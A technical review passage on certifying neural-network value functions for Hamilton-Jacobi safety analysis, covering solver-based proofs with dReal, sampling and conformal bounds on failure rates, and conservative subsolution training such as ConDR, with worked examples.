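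*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) applies sub- and supersolutions to ordinary differential equations, including some whose solutions become infinite in finite time. It verifies the resulting bounds with interval arithmetic, which the solver in the next method also uses.

### Proving that no counterexample exists

In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) use the solver dReal to prove that the residual is below ε₂ everywhere, which sampling cannot establish. The same group later used dReal for the travel cost.

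dReal is a satisfiability solver: given a formula, it looks for values of the variables that make the formula true. CARe writes the network as an explicit formula and differentiates it symbolically. It then asks dReal for a state at which the terminal error exceeds ε₁, or a state and a time at which the residual exceeds ε₂. If no such point exists, the formula is unsatisfiable and both limits hold throughout the domain. CARe splits the query into parts, such as "the terminal error is above ε₁" and "the terminal error is below −ε₁", and runs them in parallel. A counterexample to any part stops the rest.

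Interval arithmetic lets a solver rule out infinitely many points at once. Suppose we want to prove that x − x² never exceeds 0.35 for x between 0 and 1. On the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, x is at most 0.6 and x² is at least 0.25, so the difference is at most 0.35. The same calculation works on each of the ten intervals of width 0.1, and together they prove the claim. The true maximum is 0.25, and proving a limit of 0.26 takes a hundred intervals of width 0.01. With three variables, dividing each range ten times more finely multiplies the number of boxes by a thousand, so a tight limit can take far more computation to prove than a loose one.

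No algorithm can decide every formula that contains functions such as the sine. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, propose a weaker requirement, which dReal meets. The solver must answer either that the formula is unsatisfiable or that a version loosened by a small amount δ is satisfiable. An "unsatisfiable" answer applies to the exact formula, so it proves that no counterexample exists. A reported counterexample may be false, because the residual there might be just below ε₂. A false counterexample leads to some unnecessary training but cannot produce a false certificate. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) adds that dReal produces logical proofs of its answers, which a separate theorem prover can check.

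This query also involves the maximum over inputs. CARe needs a formula for the Hamiltonian without phrases such as "for every control", and the closed form for control-affine systems provides one. Without the closed form, the statement that H is below some number c has to be written as "for every control there is a disturbance with p · f < c". Formulas with "for every" need separate procedures, and *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) develops ones that combine interval methods with numerical optimisation and a search for counterexamples.

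When dReal finds a counterexample, CARe trains the network further with extra samples near that point, then runs dReal again. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Because the worst region determines the certificate, the training loss includes the largest error in each batch as well as the average. Researchers are still studying which counterexamples help most. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), which deals with discrete-time systems under a fixed controller, argues that a more global and structured search guides training better.

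Solanki and colleagues state the same error bound, ε₁ + ε₂(T − t), but one step of their proof is wrong. They introduce an auxiliary game that adds ε₂ per second to the margin until the worst moment, and claim that its value solves the equation shifted by ε₂. For a system that does not move, the worst moment in this game is always the first, so the value is l(x) at all times, whereas the solution of the shifted equation is l(x) + ε₂(T − t). The bound is still correct, because the comparison argument proves it without the auxiliary game.

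### The double-integrator run

Solanki and colleagues tested CARe on the double integrator over one second. They computed a forward reachable set, which contains the states that the system can reach from a given initial set. The network had one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons, after a layer that supplies powers of the inputs such as t² and x². They assigned 5% of the total tolerance ε to the terminal error and 95% to the residual, so ε = 0.30 meant ε₁ = 0.015 and ε₂ = 0.285. After each success they reduced ε by 10%:

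| Iteration | ε | Training before the check (s) | Check (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 837 | 1,367 | Certified |
| 2 | 0.27 | none | 22 | Counterexample |
| 3 | 0.27 | 181 | 2,735 | Certified |
| 4 | 0.243 | none | 5,537 | Certified |
| 5 | 0.2187 | none | 237 | Counterexample |

After the fifth check, further training could not bring even the sampled loss below 0.2187, so the final certificate is ε = 0.243. The five checks took about 2 hours and 45 minutes in total, compared with 17 minutes for the training listed in the table. Each successful check took about twice as long as the previous one and certified an ε 10% smaller. Three checks are too few to establish a trend, but the increase is consistent with how interval methods work. Solanki and colleagues say that dReal limits network size in practice. Liu's verifier handled a network with 50 times as many hidden units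 in much less time, although on a problem without a time variable.

To judge whether 0.243 is small, it helps to translate it into distance. The function that defines the initial set is

g(x) = x₁² + x₂² − R²

Subtracting a constant from g subtracts the same constant from the value function everywhere. The set {V ≤ 0.243} is therefore the set the system can reach from the larger initial set {g ≤ 0.243}, a disc of radius √(R² + 0.243). The paper's text gives R² = 0.5, a radius of 0.707, so the tolerance has the same effect as increasing the initial disc's radius by 22%, to 0.862. For the inner approximation, the radius shrinks to 0.507.

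These figures assume the network is exact. If it is wrong by the full 0.243 in the unfavourable direction, the certified outer set can be as large as {V ≤ 0.486}, which corresponds to an initial radius of 0.993.

A figure caption in the same paper gives the initial radius as 0.25 instead. With that radius, the tolerance more than doubles the radius, to 0.553, and the inner approximation could be empty because the lowest value of g is −0.0625, which is above −0.243. How useful the certificate is therefore depends heavily on which radius is correct.

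### A kink keeps the residual large

A larger network and a faster solver would allow a smaller ε in many problems, but not all. The following limit is an original calculation, not a result from the cited papers.

The earlier one-dimensional example was ẋ = d, where V = 1 − |x| − τ and H = −|p|. The peak of V at x = 0 falls at rate 1.

Let Vθ be any differentiable function on the whole line with a terminal error of at most ε₁ and a residual of at most ε₂. Write M(τ) for its highest value over all x. At the highest point, the slope in x is zero, so the Hamiltonian is zero and the residual is simply ∂Vθ/∂τ. This must be at least −ε₂, so the peak of Vθ can fall no faster than ε₂. It starts at a height of at least 1 − ε₁, which gives

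M(τ) ≥ 1 − ε₁ − ε₂τ

The true value is nowhere above 1 − τ. From the error bound,

M(τ) ≤ 1 − τ + ε₁ + ε₂τ

Both can hold only if ε₁ + ε₂τ ≥ τ/2, or

ε₂ ≥ 1/2 − ε₁/τ

This argument applies to differentiable networks of any size, so over a one-second horizon CARe could never certify an ε below 0.5 for this system with such a network, however long the network was trained.

The limit is sharp. Replace |x| by the smooth function √(x² + η²) with a tiny η, and let the peak fall at a rate c:

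Vθ = 1 − √(x² + η²) − cτ

The residual ranges from −c at the peak to almost 1 − c far from it. With half a unit of time to go, and ignoring terms of size η, the results are:

| Rate c | Largest residual | Actual value error | Error bound | States certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.375 | \|x\| < 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | \|x\| < 0.5 |

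The function with c = 1 is almost exactly right, but its certificate is useless because the bound applies the residual at the peak to every state. The function with c = 0.5 has the smallest possible residual but is too high by 0.25 everywhere, so it classifies the unsafe states with |x| between 0.5 and 0.75 as safe. Subtracting the error bound recovers the true safe set exactly. In this problem, training to minimize the largest residual makes the raw value function less accurate but improves the certificate.

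The limit applies to two-sided residual bounds. The residual of the function with c = 1 is never positive, which is enough to guarantee that the function is at or below V, up to η. Training methods designed to produce such one-sided residuals can therefore avoid the problem.

The limit also applies when the margin is smooth. With l = 1 − x², the value is V = 1 − (|x| + τ)², which has a kink at x = 0 for every τ > 0. The true peak falls by τ², and the same calculation gives ε₁ + ε₂τ ≥ τ²/2.

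Other creases can have the same effect, even where V has no peak. Near a crease, a smooth function that follows V closely must have slopes between those on the two sides. If the same control and disturbance are optimal on both sides, the Hamiltonian is usually linear between the two slopes, and the residual can still be small. If the best input switches at the crease, as it does in the example, the Hamiltonian is usually not linear between them, and some residual must remain. The maximum and minimum over inputs therefore still limit how small the error bound can be, even though they dropped out of its proof.

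A network with kinks could avoid the limit. A ReLU network can represent 1 − |x| − τ exactly. So can a network of the form l + τ·N with N = −1, because l already has the kink. With the smooth margin 1 − x², N would need a kink, because it would have to equal −2|x| − τ. But such a network has no gradient at the kink, so a query based on derivatives cannot check it there. A solver would have to test the slopes of all touching functions, as the definition of a viscosity solution requires.

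The limit also restricts Hofgard's theorem. The theorem assumes that the largest residual tends to zero along with the terminal error, which no sequence of differentiable networks can achieve in the example. Hofgard's residual includes the comparison with l, which changes the constant but not the conclusion. With a horizon of one second and a terminal error no larger than the residual, a similar calculation shows that the residual is at least 1/7. Without the assumption of a classical solution, the theorem would still be true for this problem, but it would not apply to any sequence of differentiable networks.

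Strictly, the assumption fails for Air3D, though Hofgard considers it unproblematic there. The margin √(x₁² + x₂²) − β, where β is the collision radius, has a sharp point where the two aircraft coincide. That point lies deep inside the failure set, and a smoother margin would remove it. A crease at states where the evader does equally well by turning left or right would be harder to remove. Such a crease might occur where the two aircraft face each other, and Hofgard found the DeepReach network least accurate there.

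## Probabilistic bounds from sampled states and simulated trajectories

The solver checks took hours for a network with 16 neurons and two state variables. Simulation takes far less computation. A computer can simulate the learned controller on a nine-dimensional system from a million random starting states and count the failures. This can bound how common failures are, though not the error at every state, and the number of simulations needed does not grow with the dimension.

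### Why a sample cannot bound the largest error

As with residuals, the largest value error in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest error anywhere. A Lipschitz constant L for the error gives an upper bound, as it did for sampled disturbances. If every state lies within h of a sample, the largest error is at most L · h above the largest sampled one. But the samples have to cover the whole domain, and a grid on the unit cube with a spacing of 0.1 needs a million points in six dimensions and ten trillion in 13. Some states in the six-dimensional cube are still 0.12 from the nearest point, and reducing that distance to 0.01 takes 3.4 trillion points. Measuring the value error at a point also requires the true value there, so in practice this approach suits the residual better, though the residual's Lipschitz constant depends on the network's second derivatives.

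Random sampling has the same problem. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, 2026) studied how well simulated endpoints reveal the set of states that a system without inputs can reach at time T. They measured the error as a distance, so missing a small but remote part of the set counts as a large error. For an accuracy of r in n dimensions, they proved that the number of independent samples must grow like (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ in the worst case, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. If the initial set has the volume of a unit ball, r = 0.1 and LT = 1, their lower bound for a 95% chance of reaching that accuracy is about 7 million samples in six dimensions and 6 × 10¹⁴ in 13.

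They also simulated robot arms, and the fitted trends imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. Searching for informative initial states, instead of drawing them uniformly, reduces these factors to about 7 and 23. The lower bound doesn't cover such searches, but in the experiments they also became less efficient as the number of state variables grew.

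### Moving the threshold instead of bounding the error

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, avoid the value error by simulating the controller that the learned value induces, which at each moment applies the control that maximises ∇Vθ · f. Let J(x) be the lowest margin along the simulated trajectory from x over the full horizon. In a system without a disturbance, J(x) > 0 proves that x is safe, because the simulation has found a control that keeps the margin positive. If J(x) ≤ 0, either x is unsafe or the learned controller was not good enough to keep the system safe. The method counts both cases as failures.

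Now take the highest learned value among all failing states:

δ = max { Vθ(x) : J(x) ≤ 0 }

Every state with Vθ(x) > δ is safe, because no failing state has a learned value above δ. This argument uses neither the true value function nor a bound on the value error. The network only has to give safe states higher values than failing ones.

The trolley shows how large the difference can be. With γ = 0.99, its discounted value at x metres from the wall is 1 − 2γˣ. Over a horizon of 200 steps, the failing states are those up to 200 metres from the wall, and the highest discounted value among them is 0.73. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.73 therefore leaves exactly the states from which the trolley does not crash within the horizon. But the value error at 200 metres is 1.73, and a uniform bound that large would certify no states, because the discounted value is always below 1.

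The simulations also test the controller, which a bound on the value error does not. If a network had small value errors but badly wrong gradients, its controller would fail in simulation, which would lead to a higher threshold. Shifting the threshold does not repair the controller, however. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) applies a similar shift to a learned value function and notes that the gradients stay the same.

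### How many failure-free samples are enough

Computing δ exactly would again mean maximising over a continuous domain. Lin and Bansal approximate it in rounds. In each round, they draw N new random states with learned values above the current threshold and simulate the controller from each. If any simulations fail, they raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the states where those simulations started. They stop after a round without failures, which in their experience takes three or four rounds.

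The final threshold is probably still below δ, so a few failing states remain above it. The last round limits how common they are. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of the states above the threshold fail. Each random state then survives with probability below 1 − ε, and all N survive with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To make this chance at most β, we need

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁹, this gives N ≈ 20,700. After that many simulations without a failure, we can say with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹ that less than 0.1% of the states above the threshold fail. N does not depend on the state dimension, because each simulation only shows whether one random state fails. Raising the confidence from 1 − 10⁻⁹ to 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ takes only about 16,000 more samples, whereas reducing ε tenfold multiplies the number of samples by ten.

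Lin and Bansal derive their guarantee from scenario optimisation, a general method for problems with infinitely many constraints. It solves the problem with a random sample of the constraints and then bounds the probability that a new constraint violates the solution. Here the unknown is the threshold, and each failing state adds the constraint that the threshold be at least its learned value. Their formula is

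N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + 1)

This bound requires about 43,400 samples in the example above, roughly twice as many as the direct calculation. The paper uses ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, for which the bound gives 75,683 samples.

Running several rounds slightly weakens the confidence, because each round is another chance to accept a threshold with too many failures. If the procedure allows ten rounds, the chance that it ever accepts such a threshold is at most 10β. About 2,300 extra samples per round bring this bound back down to β.

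### Results for vehicles and rockets

Lin and Bansal first tested the method on a car with three state variables, for which they could compute the true tube on a grid. They stopped one network's training after 8,000 epochs instead of 100,000. Its threshold was 0.37, more than the 0.25-metre radius of the obstacle. The worst errors were at headings near π, but the single threshold made the safe set smaller at every heading. They then used a second network to sort the states into ten groups by predicted safety and gave each group its own threshold, which increased the certified volume by 35%. The fully trained network's threshold was −0.0016, so the correction slightly enlarged its safe set.

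The larger tests were a nine-dimensional problem with three cars and a six-dimensional rocket landing. The three cars all steer to avoid one another, so the problem is cooperative, unlike the pursuit game that Bansal and Tomlin solved. The correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. The rocket must reach a landing zone, so the inequalities reverse.

Lin and Bansal then drew a million new states from each certified set. The failure rate was 5 in a million for each of the two larger problems, 3 in a million for the undertrained car network, and 32 in a million for the fully trained one. All are far below the promised limit of 1,000 in a million.

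### Allowing some failures

A single failing state with a high learned value can push the threshold up and remove a large part of the safe set. In their follow-up, Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow some failures in the sample and accept a weaker guarantee in return. If k of N simulated states fail, then the failing fraction is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

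Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states from N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures when the true fraction is ε. With k = 0, it reduces to the earlier condition. In a sample of 100,000 with β = 10⁻⁹, no failures support a limit of about 0.0002, ten failures 0.0004, and a hundred failures 0.0017.

The same formula gives a stronger guarantee for the sets that Lin and Bansal tested. Five failures in a million support an upper limit of about 0.000034 on the failure probability, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. This is roughly thirty times lower than the 0.001 they claimed.

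For the three cars, allowing failures lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% but increased the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81, apparently as a fraction of the state space.

They also improved the ranking of states. They retrained the value network to predict the simulated margin J, giving overestimates a thousand times the weight of underestimates, but kept the original controller. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the certified volumes were:

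| Problem | Original network | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the plain landing problem, trajectories from many of the recovered states leave the training region before reaching the landing zone. The original network had learned poor values for these states, although its controller could handle them. In the version with no-go zones, no threshold on the original network's values met the required safety level.

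### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds a model's error on a new example using its errors on calibration examples that it did not see in training. A score measures how wrong the model is on each example.

Suppose we have 999 calibration scores and draw one more. If all 1,000 come independently from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. The chance that it exceeds the 990th smallest calibration score is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds for any distribution and any model, however inaccurate. Independence can also be relaxed to exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores does not change their joint distribution.

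*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) defines the score as the amount by which the learned value Vθ exceeds the value the learned controller achieves in simulation. If the 990th smallest score is 0.08, then the value achieved from a new state is at least Vθ − 0.08 with 99% probability.

This 99% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration states, about one set in twenty gives a bound that fails at more than 1.6% of new states. In a safety claim about a particular network and calibration set, the confidence β should account for this variation.

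Lin and Bansal use −J as the score in conformal prediction. The fraction of safe states then follows a Beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1, and requiring confidence 1 − β gives exactly the formula from scenario optimisation. They prove that split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data, is a special case of scenario optimisation with discarded samples, so choosing one method over the other does not strengthen the guarantee.

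The guarantee depends on which states the probability covers. Lin and Bansal draw their samples from inside the set they want to certify, so at most a fraction ε of that set fails. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the probability that a state drawn from the whole domain receives a certificate and fails. With the paper's ε of 0.1, half of the certified states could fail if a fifth of the domain receives certificates.

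### What a fraction of states can hide

Lin and Bansal guarantee, with confidence 1 − β over the random samples, that the learned controller fails on the simulated model from at most a fraction ε of the certified set, weighted by the sampling distribution. For a system without a disturbance, the fraction that is truly unsafe is no larger.

The required sample size does not depend on the dimension, but a region with a fixed share of the volume can span more of each coordinate's range as the dimension grows. If the certified set were a nine-dimensional box, a smaller box spanning 46% of each coordinate's range would occupy less than 0.1% of the volume. In 13 dimensions, the smaller box could span 58%. Every state in it could be unsafe without violating ε = 0.001. The residual bound of Givens and colleagues has a similar weakness when only samples support it. More simulations would allow a smaller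 ε, but ε = 10⁻⁹ would require about 20 billion. The chance of failure also grows with repeated use. At a failure probability of 0.001 per start, a thousand independent starts have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

The failure rate also depends on how states are weighted. Lin and Bansal sample uniformly, but a system with a safety filter often returns to the edge of the safe set. If all the failing states lie in a layer near the edge that holds 1% of the volume, an overall failure rate of 0.1% means that one in ten states in the layer fails. An opponent who can choose the starting state can pick a failing one even if the overall rate is low.

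Tabbara and colleagues address the first of these problems by certifying whole trajectories. They first calibrate the value at which their filter takes over from the ordinary controller. They acknowledge that a new switching rule changes which states the system visits, so the calibration states may no longer be representative. They therefore run a second calibration, in which they start the complete system, including the filter, from initial states drawn from the distribution expected in use and record the lowest margin on each trajectory. This weights states near the edge by how often the system visits them.

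The second calibration is also necessary because the first compares the network with simulated values that use Fisac's discount. On the trolley with γ = 0.99, the first would therefore accept a positive value at 100 metres even though a crash is certain. The second uses the undiscounted margin, so it would detect the crash if the simulation ran long enough.

Their version with several networks again has the problem of maximising over estimates. It keeps using the ordinary controller as long as any network's lower bound is positive, so one overestimate is enough to delay the switch. If each of five bounds has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 25%.

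Smith and colleagues add local checks during operation. In a simulated 12-dimensional drone race, their system uses a coarse certificate computed in advance. If the current state lies outside the certified region, the system tests a small ball of states near the region's edge. It simulates 158 random starts from the ball and, if any fail, shrinks the ball to exclude them. If the state passes neither test, the system hands it to a conventional planner. This focuses the sampling on the relevant region, but each guarantee applies to random states from that region rather than to the drone's current state. Smith and colleagues say that their bounds do not apply to the distribution of states during operation.

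The proof of their coarse certificate also has a gap. It uses bounds on how far neighbouring trajectories drift apart at each of 30 time steps, and all 30 bounds must hold together. The 158 samples are enough to support each bound separately, but applying the scenario formula to all 30 unknowns at once would require about 740 samples. The online computation also takes 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond control step.

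None of these methods guarantees safety from an individual state against every possible disturbance. Jingqi Li and co-authors do certify individual states, using Lipschitz constants of the dynamics instead of probabilities estimated from samples.

### When the simulation includes a disturbance

Both of Lin and Bansal's papers leave out the disturbance, and their argument depends on this because a simulated trajectory that avoids failure then proves that its starting state is safe. If the system had a disturbance, the trajectory would prove only that the controller withstood the disturbance in that simulation, and a stronger one might have caused a failure.

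Random disturbances can be much weaker than the worst case. In the system ẋ = d with |d| ≤ 1, the worst disturbance moves the state by 0.5 in half a unit of time. If the simulation draws d uniformly at each of 50 time steps, the total movement has a standard deviation of only 0.04. No practical number of simulations would come close to the worst case.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found the same weakness in a simulated rover with errors in its estimated position and heading. They simulated 10,000 trajectories with random errors from each state on a grid and kept the lowest margin. A worst-case calculation found many unsafe states that the simulations had missed, even though the results had stabilised after a tenth of the runs. A sampled minimum that has stopped changing is therefore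 poor evidence that the sample has found the true minimum.

A natural improvement is to use the learned gradient to choose the disturbance d that minimises ∇Vθ · f. MADR, a training method that Givens and colleagues use for comparison, chooses its simulated disturbances this way. This gives a strong test when the gradient is accurate, but an error that inflates the learned value can also weaken the test that should detect it. In the same one-dimensional system, the state x = 0.8 fails within half a unit of time if the disturbance pushes outwards. Suppose the network has the wrong slope between 0.3 and 0.8, so that its value rises with x. The disturbance chosen from this slope pushes inwards, the state drifts to 0.3, and the lowest margin in the simulation is 0.2.

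Simulating several disturbance policies from each state and keeping the lowest margin makes such mistakes more likely to be noticed. Each added policy can lower that margin, but not below the worst case for that controller, so the sampled failure rate is still too optimistic unless one of the policies is close to the worst.

Once the controller is fixed, finding the worst disturbance is itself a reachability problem. The Hamiltonian then has no maximum over controls, only a minimum over disturbances and estimation errors. Lin and colleagues solve this problem on a grid. When the controller is too complicated to compute this minimum exactly, they use a lower bound on the Hamiltonian, which keeps the result conservative. Their systems have only three state variables, so the method does not remove the need for simulation in higher dimensions.

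Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) applies conformal prediction to complete trajectories under disturbances. Its guarantee holds for new trajectories that are exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. It covers wind that behaves as it did during calibration, but not an opponent who adapts to the controller.

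The model can also be wrong. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) learns the dynamics from data and uses conformal prediction to put intervals around the model's predictions. A reachability analysis then uses these intervals to check whether the system is likely to remain safe over a fixed number of steps. The method assumes that future transitions resemble the calibration data, rather than that the simulator is correct. A new controller can violate this assumption by taking the system to states that are rare in the data.

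## Training the error to fall on the safe side

Simulation can show how often a learned controller fails, but it does not change the network. Another approach is to train the network so that its remaining errors make the learned value too low rather than too high.

### One inequality is enough

Take a differentiable function W that satisfies two conditions at every state and time:

W ≤ l and ∂W/∂τ ≤ H(x, ∇W)

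W is then a subsolution, so W ≤ V by the comparison principle. The learned unsafe set {W ≤ 0} therefore contains the true tube, and no unsafe state is classified as safe.

Following a trajectory gives a second proof and also yields a controller. Start at x with time-to-go τ, and always apply the control that attains the maximum in H(x, ∇W). Whatever the disturbance does, ∇W · f is at least H, so

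d/ds W(τ − s, x(s)) = ∇W · f − ∂W/∂τ ≥ H − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0

W never falls along the trajectory and never exceeds l, so the margin l never drops below the starting value of W. The gradient of W therefore gives a safe control from every state with W > 0. A small value error does not guarantee this, as the ripple example showed. Jang and Xiao note that the second condition needs to hold only where W > 0, because trajectories that start there stay there.

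### Smooth subsolutions when only the disturbance acts

In the one-dimensional example, ẋ = d with V = 1 − |x| − τ, the kink rules out a small two-sided residual, but a smooth subsolution can still be as close to V as we like. One is the rounded function used earlier:

W = 1 − √(x² + η²) − τ

The approximation's residual is never positive, and the approximation stays below l and within η of V. With η = 0.01 and half a unit of time left, its unsafe set starts at |x| = 0.4999 instead of 0.5.

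This works because the example has a disturbance and no control. The second condition is then ∂W/∂τ ≤ ∇W · f(x, d) for every d. Each of these inequalities is linear in W, so the average of two subsolutions is also a subsolution. Equivalently, the Hamiltonian is concave in the gradient. *Weak KAM aspects of convex Hamilton-Jacobi equations with Neumann type boundary conditions* (2009) proves the corresponding fact for equations that are convex under the opposite sign convention.

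Smoothing V averages it over nearby states, so the smoothed function almost satisfies the inequality. Suppose V has slope at most K, f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the average covers a radius r. Averaging changes V by at most Kr, and using f at the center instead of at each nearby state changes the Hamiltonian by at most LKr. Subtracting Kr + LKrτ from the average corrects both errors and gives a subsolution within 2Kr + LKrτ of V. *An Illustrated Guide of the Modern Approaches of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2018) uses the same averaging argument.

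For polynomials, an algorithm can enforce the inequality exactly. *Relaxing The Hamilton Jacobi Bellman Equation To Construct Inner And Outer Bounds* (2019) proves that polynomial subsolutions exist for a class of problems in which a single player minimises a cost. *Polynomial Approximation of Value Functions and Nonlinear Controller Design with Performance Bounds* (Jones and Peet, 2020) proves that these subsolutions can approach the true value. Jones and Peet search for polynomials whose slack in the inequality is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. As the degree grows, the average error tends to zero, though the largest error need not. The number of coefficients limits the method, because a polynomial of degree 8 has 495 in four variables and 319,770 in fourteen.

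### Where the control is undecided

With a control u, the inequality only has to hold for some value of u, and the average of two functions that satisfy it can fail to satisfy it. Jang and Xiao give the example of a car with a maximum turn rate of 1.1. If two functions have slopes +a and −a in the heading, turning contributes 1.1a to each Hamiltonian. Their average has zero slope in the heading, so turning contributes nothing to its Hamiltonian.

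For general Hamiltonians, *Convergence of the solutions of the discounted equation* (2014) shows that a smooth subsolution exists arbitrarily close to a function with kinks if the strict inequality holds for every average of the slopes that meet at each kink. This condition usually holds at a ridge, which forms where the disturbance has two equally good choices and the value is the smaller of two functions. It can fail at a valley, which forms where the control has two equally good choices and the value is the larger of two functions.

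The following example is an original calculation. A vehicle moves down at unit speed and can steer sideways, so ẏ = −1 and ẋ = u with |u| ≤ 1. The obstacle is a square with l = max(|x|, |y|) − 1. The best control steers away from the centre line, and for y > |x| with enough time to go,

V = (|x| + y)/2 − 1

At height y = 3, V is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0.5, so every state at that height is safe.

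Suppose a differentiable subsolution W were within less than 1.5 of V for |x| ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 3, with y units of time to go at height y. V is 2 at x = ±3, so W is above 0.5 there, while W is at most 0.5 at x = 0. At each height, W is therefore lowest somewhere strictly between the two sides. The slope in x is zero at that point, so steering has no first-order effect on W, and the subsolution inequality prevents the lowest value from falling as the vehicle descends. The lowest value at height 3 is then at most the lowest value at height 0, which is at most l(0, 0) = −1. But V is at least 0.5 everywhere at height 3, so W is at least 1.5 below V somewhere, which contradicts the assumption.

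Uniform approximation by smooth subsolutions therefore does not extend to general max-min problems. The volume of safe states wrongly rejected can still be very small, because W can stay close to V outside a narrow strip around x = 0 and drop steeply inside it.

Another remedy is to take the maximum of several smooth functions. The maximum of subsolutions is a subsolution even with a disturbance, because a smooth function that touches the maximum from above at some point also touches the member that is largest there from above. One member could cover escapes to the left and another escapes to the right. Jang and Xiao use a network with four outputs and take the largest. With the same training budget, this network missed 0.89% of the true safe set, compared with 1.54% for a single-output network. The four outputs marked almost identical sets as safe, though, so Jang and Xiao do not attribute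 the improvement to any particular mechanism.

### How ConDR trains

Givens and colleagues built ConDR (Conservative DeepReach) around the output

Vθ = l − τ · softplus(N(τ, x))

where N is the raw network output and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is always positive. For any weights, Vθ equals l at τ = 0 and lies below it afterwards. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, use a similar form without τ for an infinite horizon.

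Vθ can stay below l and still exceed V. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out, a state outside the failure set but inside the tube can still look safe. In the one-dimensional example, N = −5 gives Vθ ≈ 1 − |x| − 0.007τ, which misses almost the whole tube.

The remaining condition is that the residual r = ∂Vθ/∂τ − H(x, ∇Vθ) is at most zero, and only training can push the network towards it. ConDR aims for r ≤ −ε, which leaves room for error, by minimising the average of

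max(0, r + ε)

This loss alone has a useless solution. In the example, 1 − |x| − cτ has residual 1 − c, so c = 100 gives zero loss but classifies every state as unsafe from τ = 0.01 onwards. *Model Predictive Bang-Bang Controller Synthesis via Approximate Value Functions* (2024) describes the same problem for accumulated costs, where a very negative constant satisfies the relaxed conditions. It favours functions with a larger integral, and Jang and Xiao similarly reward a high average value.

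ConDR instead adds the average of

min(|r + ε|, l − Vθ)

which is zero when either condition is tight. In the example this selects c = 1 + ε. A third loss, the average of max(0, −(r + ε)), discourages residuals far below −ε. The three losses have weights 1, 1.2 and 0.15. The third is not zero at the intended solution, because r can properly be far below −ε where V equals l. Minimising the total therefore does not lead exactly to that solution.

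The intended solution V_ε satisfies the shifted problem

max{ ∂V_ε/∂τ − H(x, ∇V_ε) + ε, V_ε − l } = 0, with V_ε(0, x) = l(x)

Givens and colleagues prove that

V − ετ ≤ V_ε ≤ V

The upper bound holds because V_ε is a subsolution of the original problem. For the lower bound, subtracting ετ from V lowers the residual by ε and keeps the function below l, so V − ετ is a subsolution of the shifted problem. In the example, V_ε = 1 − |x| − (1 + ε)τ, which equals the lower bound. With ε = 0.02 and half a unit of time remaining, the unsafe set starts at |x| = 0.49.

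This theorem concerns the exact solution V_ε. A trained network solves the shifted problem only approximately, so its output may lie above V or more than ετ below it.

A corollary covers the network itself. It uses the earlier bound Vθ ≤ V + δτ, which holds when the residual never exceeds δ. Under this bound, the set {Vθ ≤ δT} contains the true tube at every time-to-go up to the horizon T. With δ = 0.05 and a horizon of two seconds, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 is enough to contain the tube. The corollary does not limit how many safe states the larger set also includes. It requires the network output, and therefore the margin l, to be differentiable, so it does not apply when l has a crease where two obstacles are equally close.

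### Comparison with a known tube

Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with MADR and with the version of DeepReach that is exact at τ = 0. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) extends the method of Feng and colleagues to problems with an adversary. It generates labels by searching for good controls while the disturbance follows the learned gradient, then searching for bad disturbances while the control follows that gradient. Its training is also partly one-sided, because it adds a penalty when the network classifies as safe a state that failed in simulation. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes how MADR's predecessor also weighted such errors more heavily in a final training phase.

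In their own tests on a six-dimensional pursuit game, Teoh and colleagues found that MADR's tube covered 7.82% of the test region, compared with 7.51% for the true tube and 4.60% for DeepReach's. They report an overlap of 0.969 between DeepReach's tube and the true one, but sets of those sizes can overlap by at most 0.61. The reported figure instead matches the overlap of the two safe sets, which are so large that their overlap can be high even when the method has missed much of the tube. Teoh and colleagues leave error bounds to future work.

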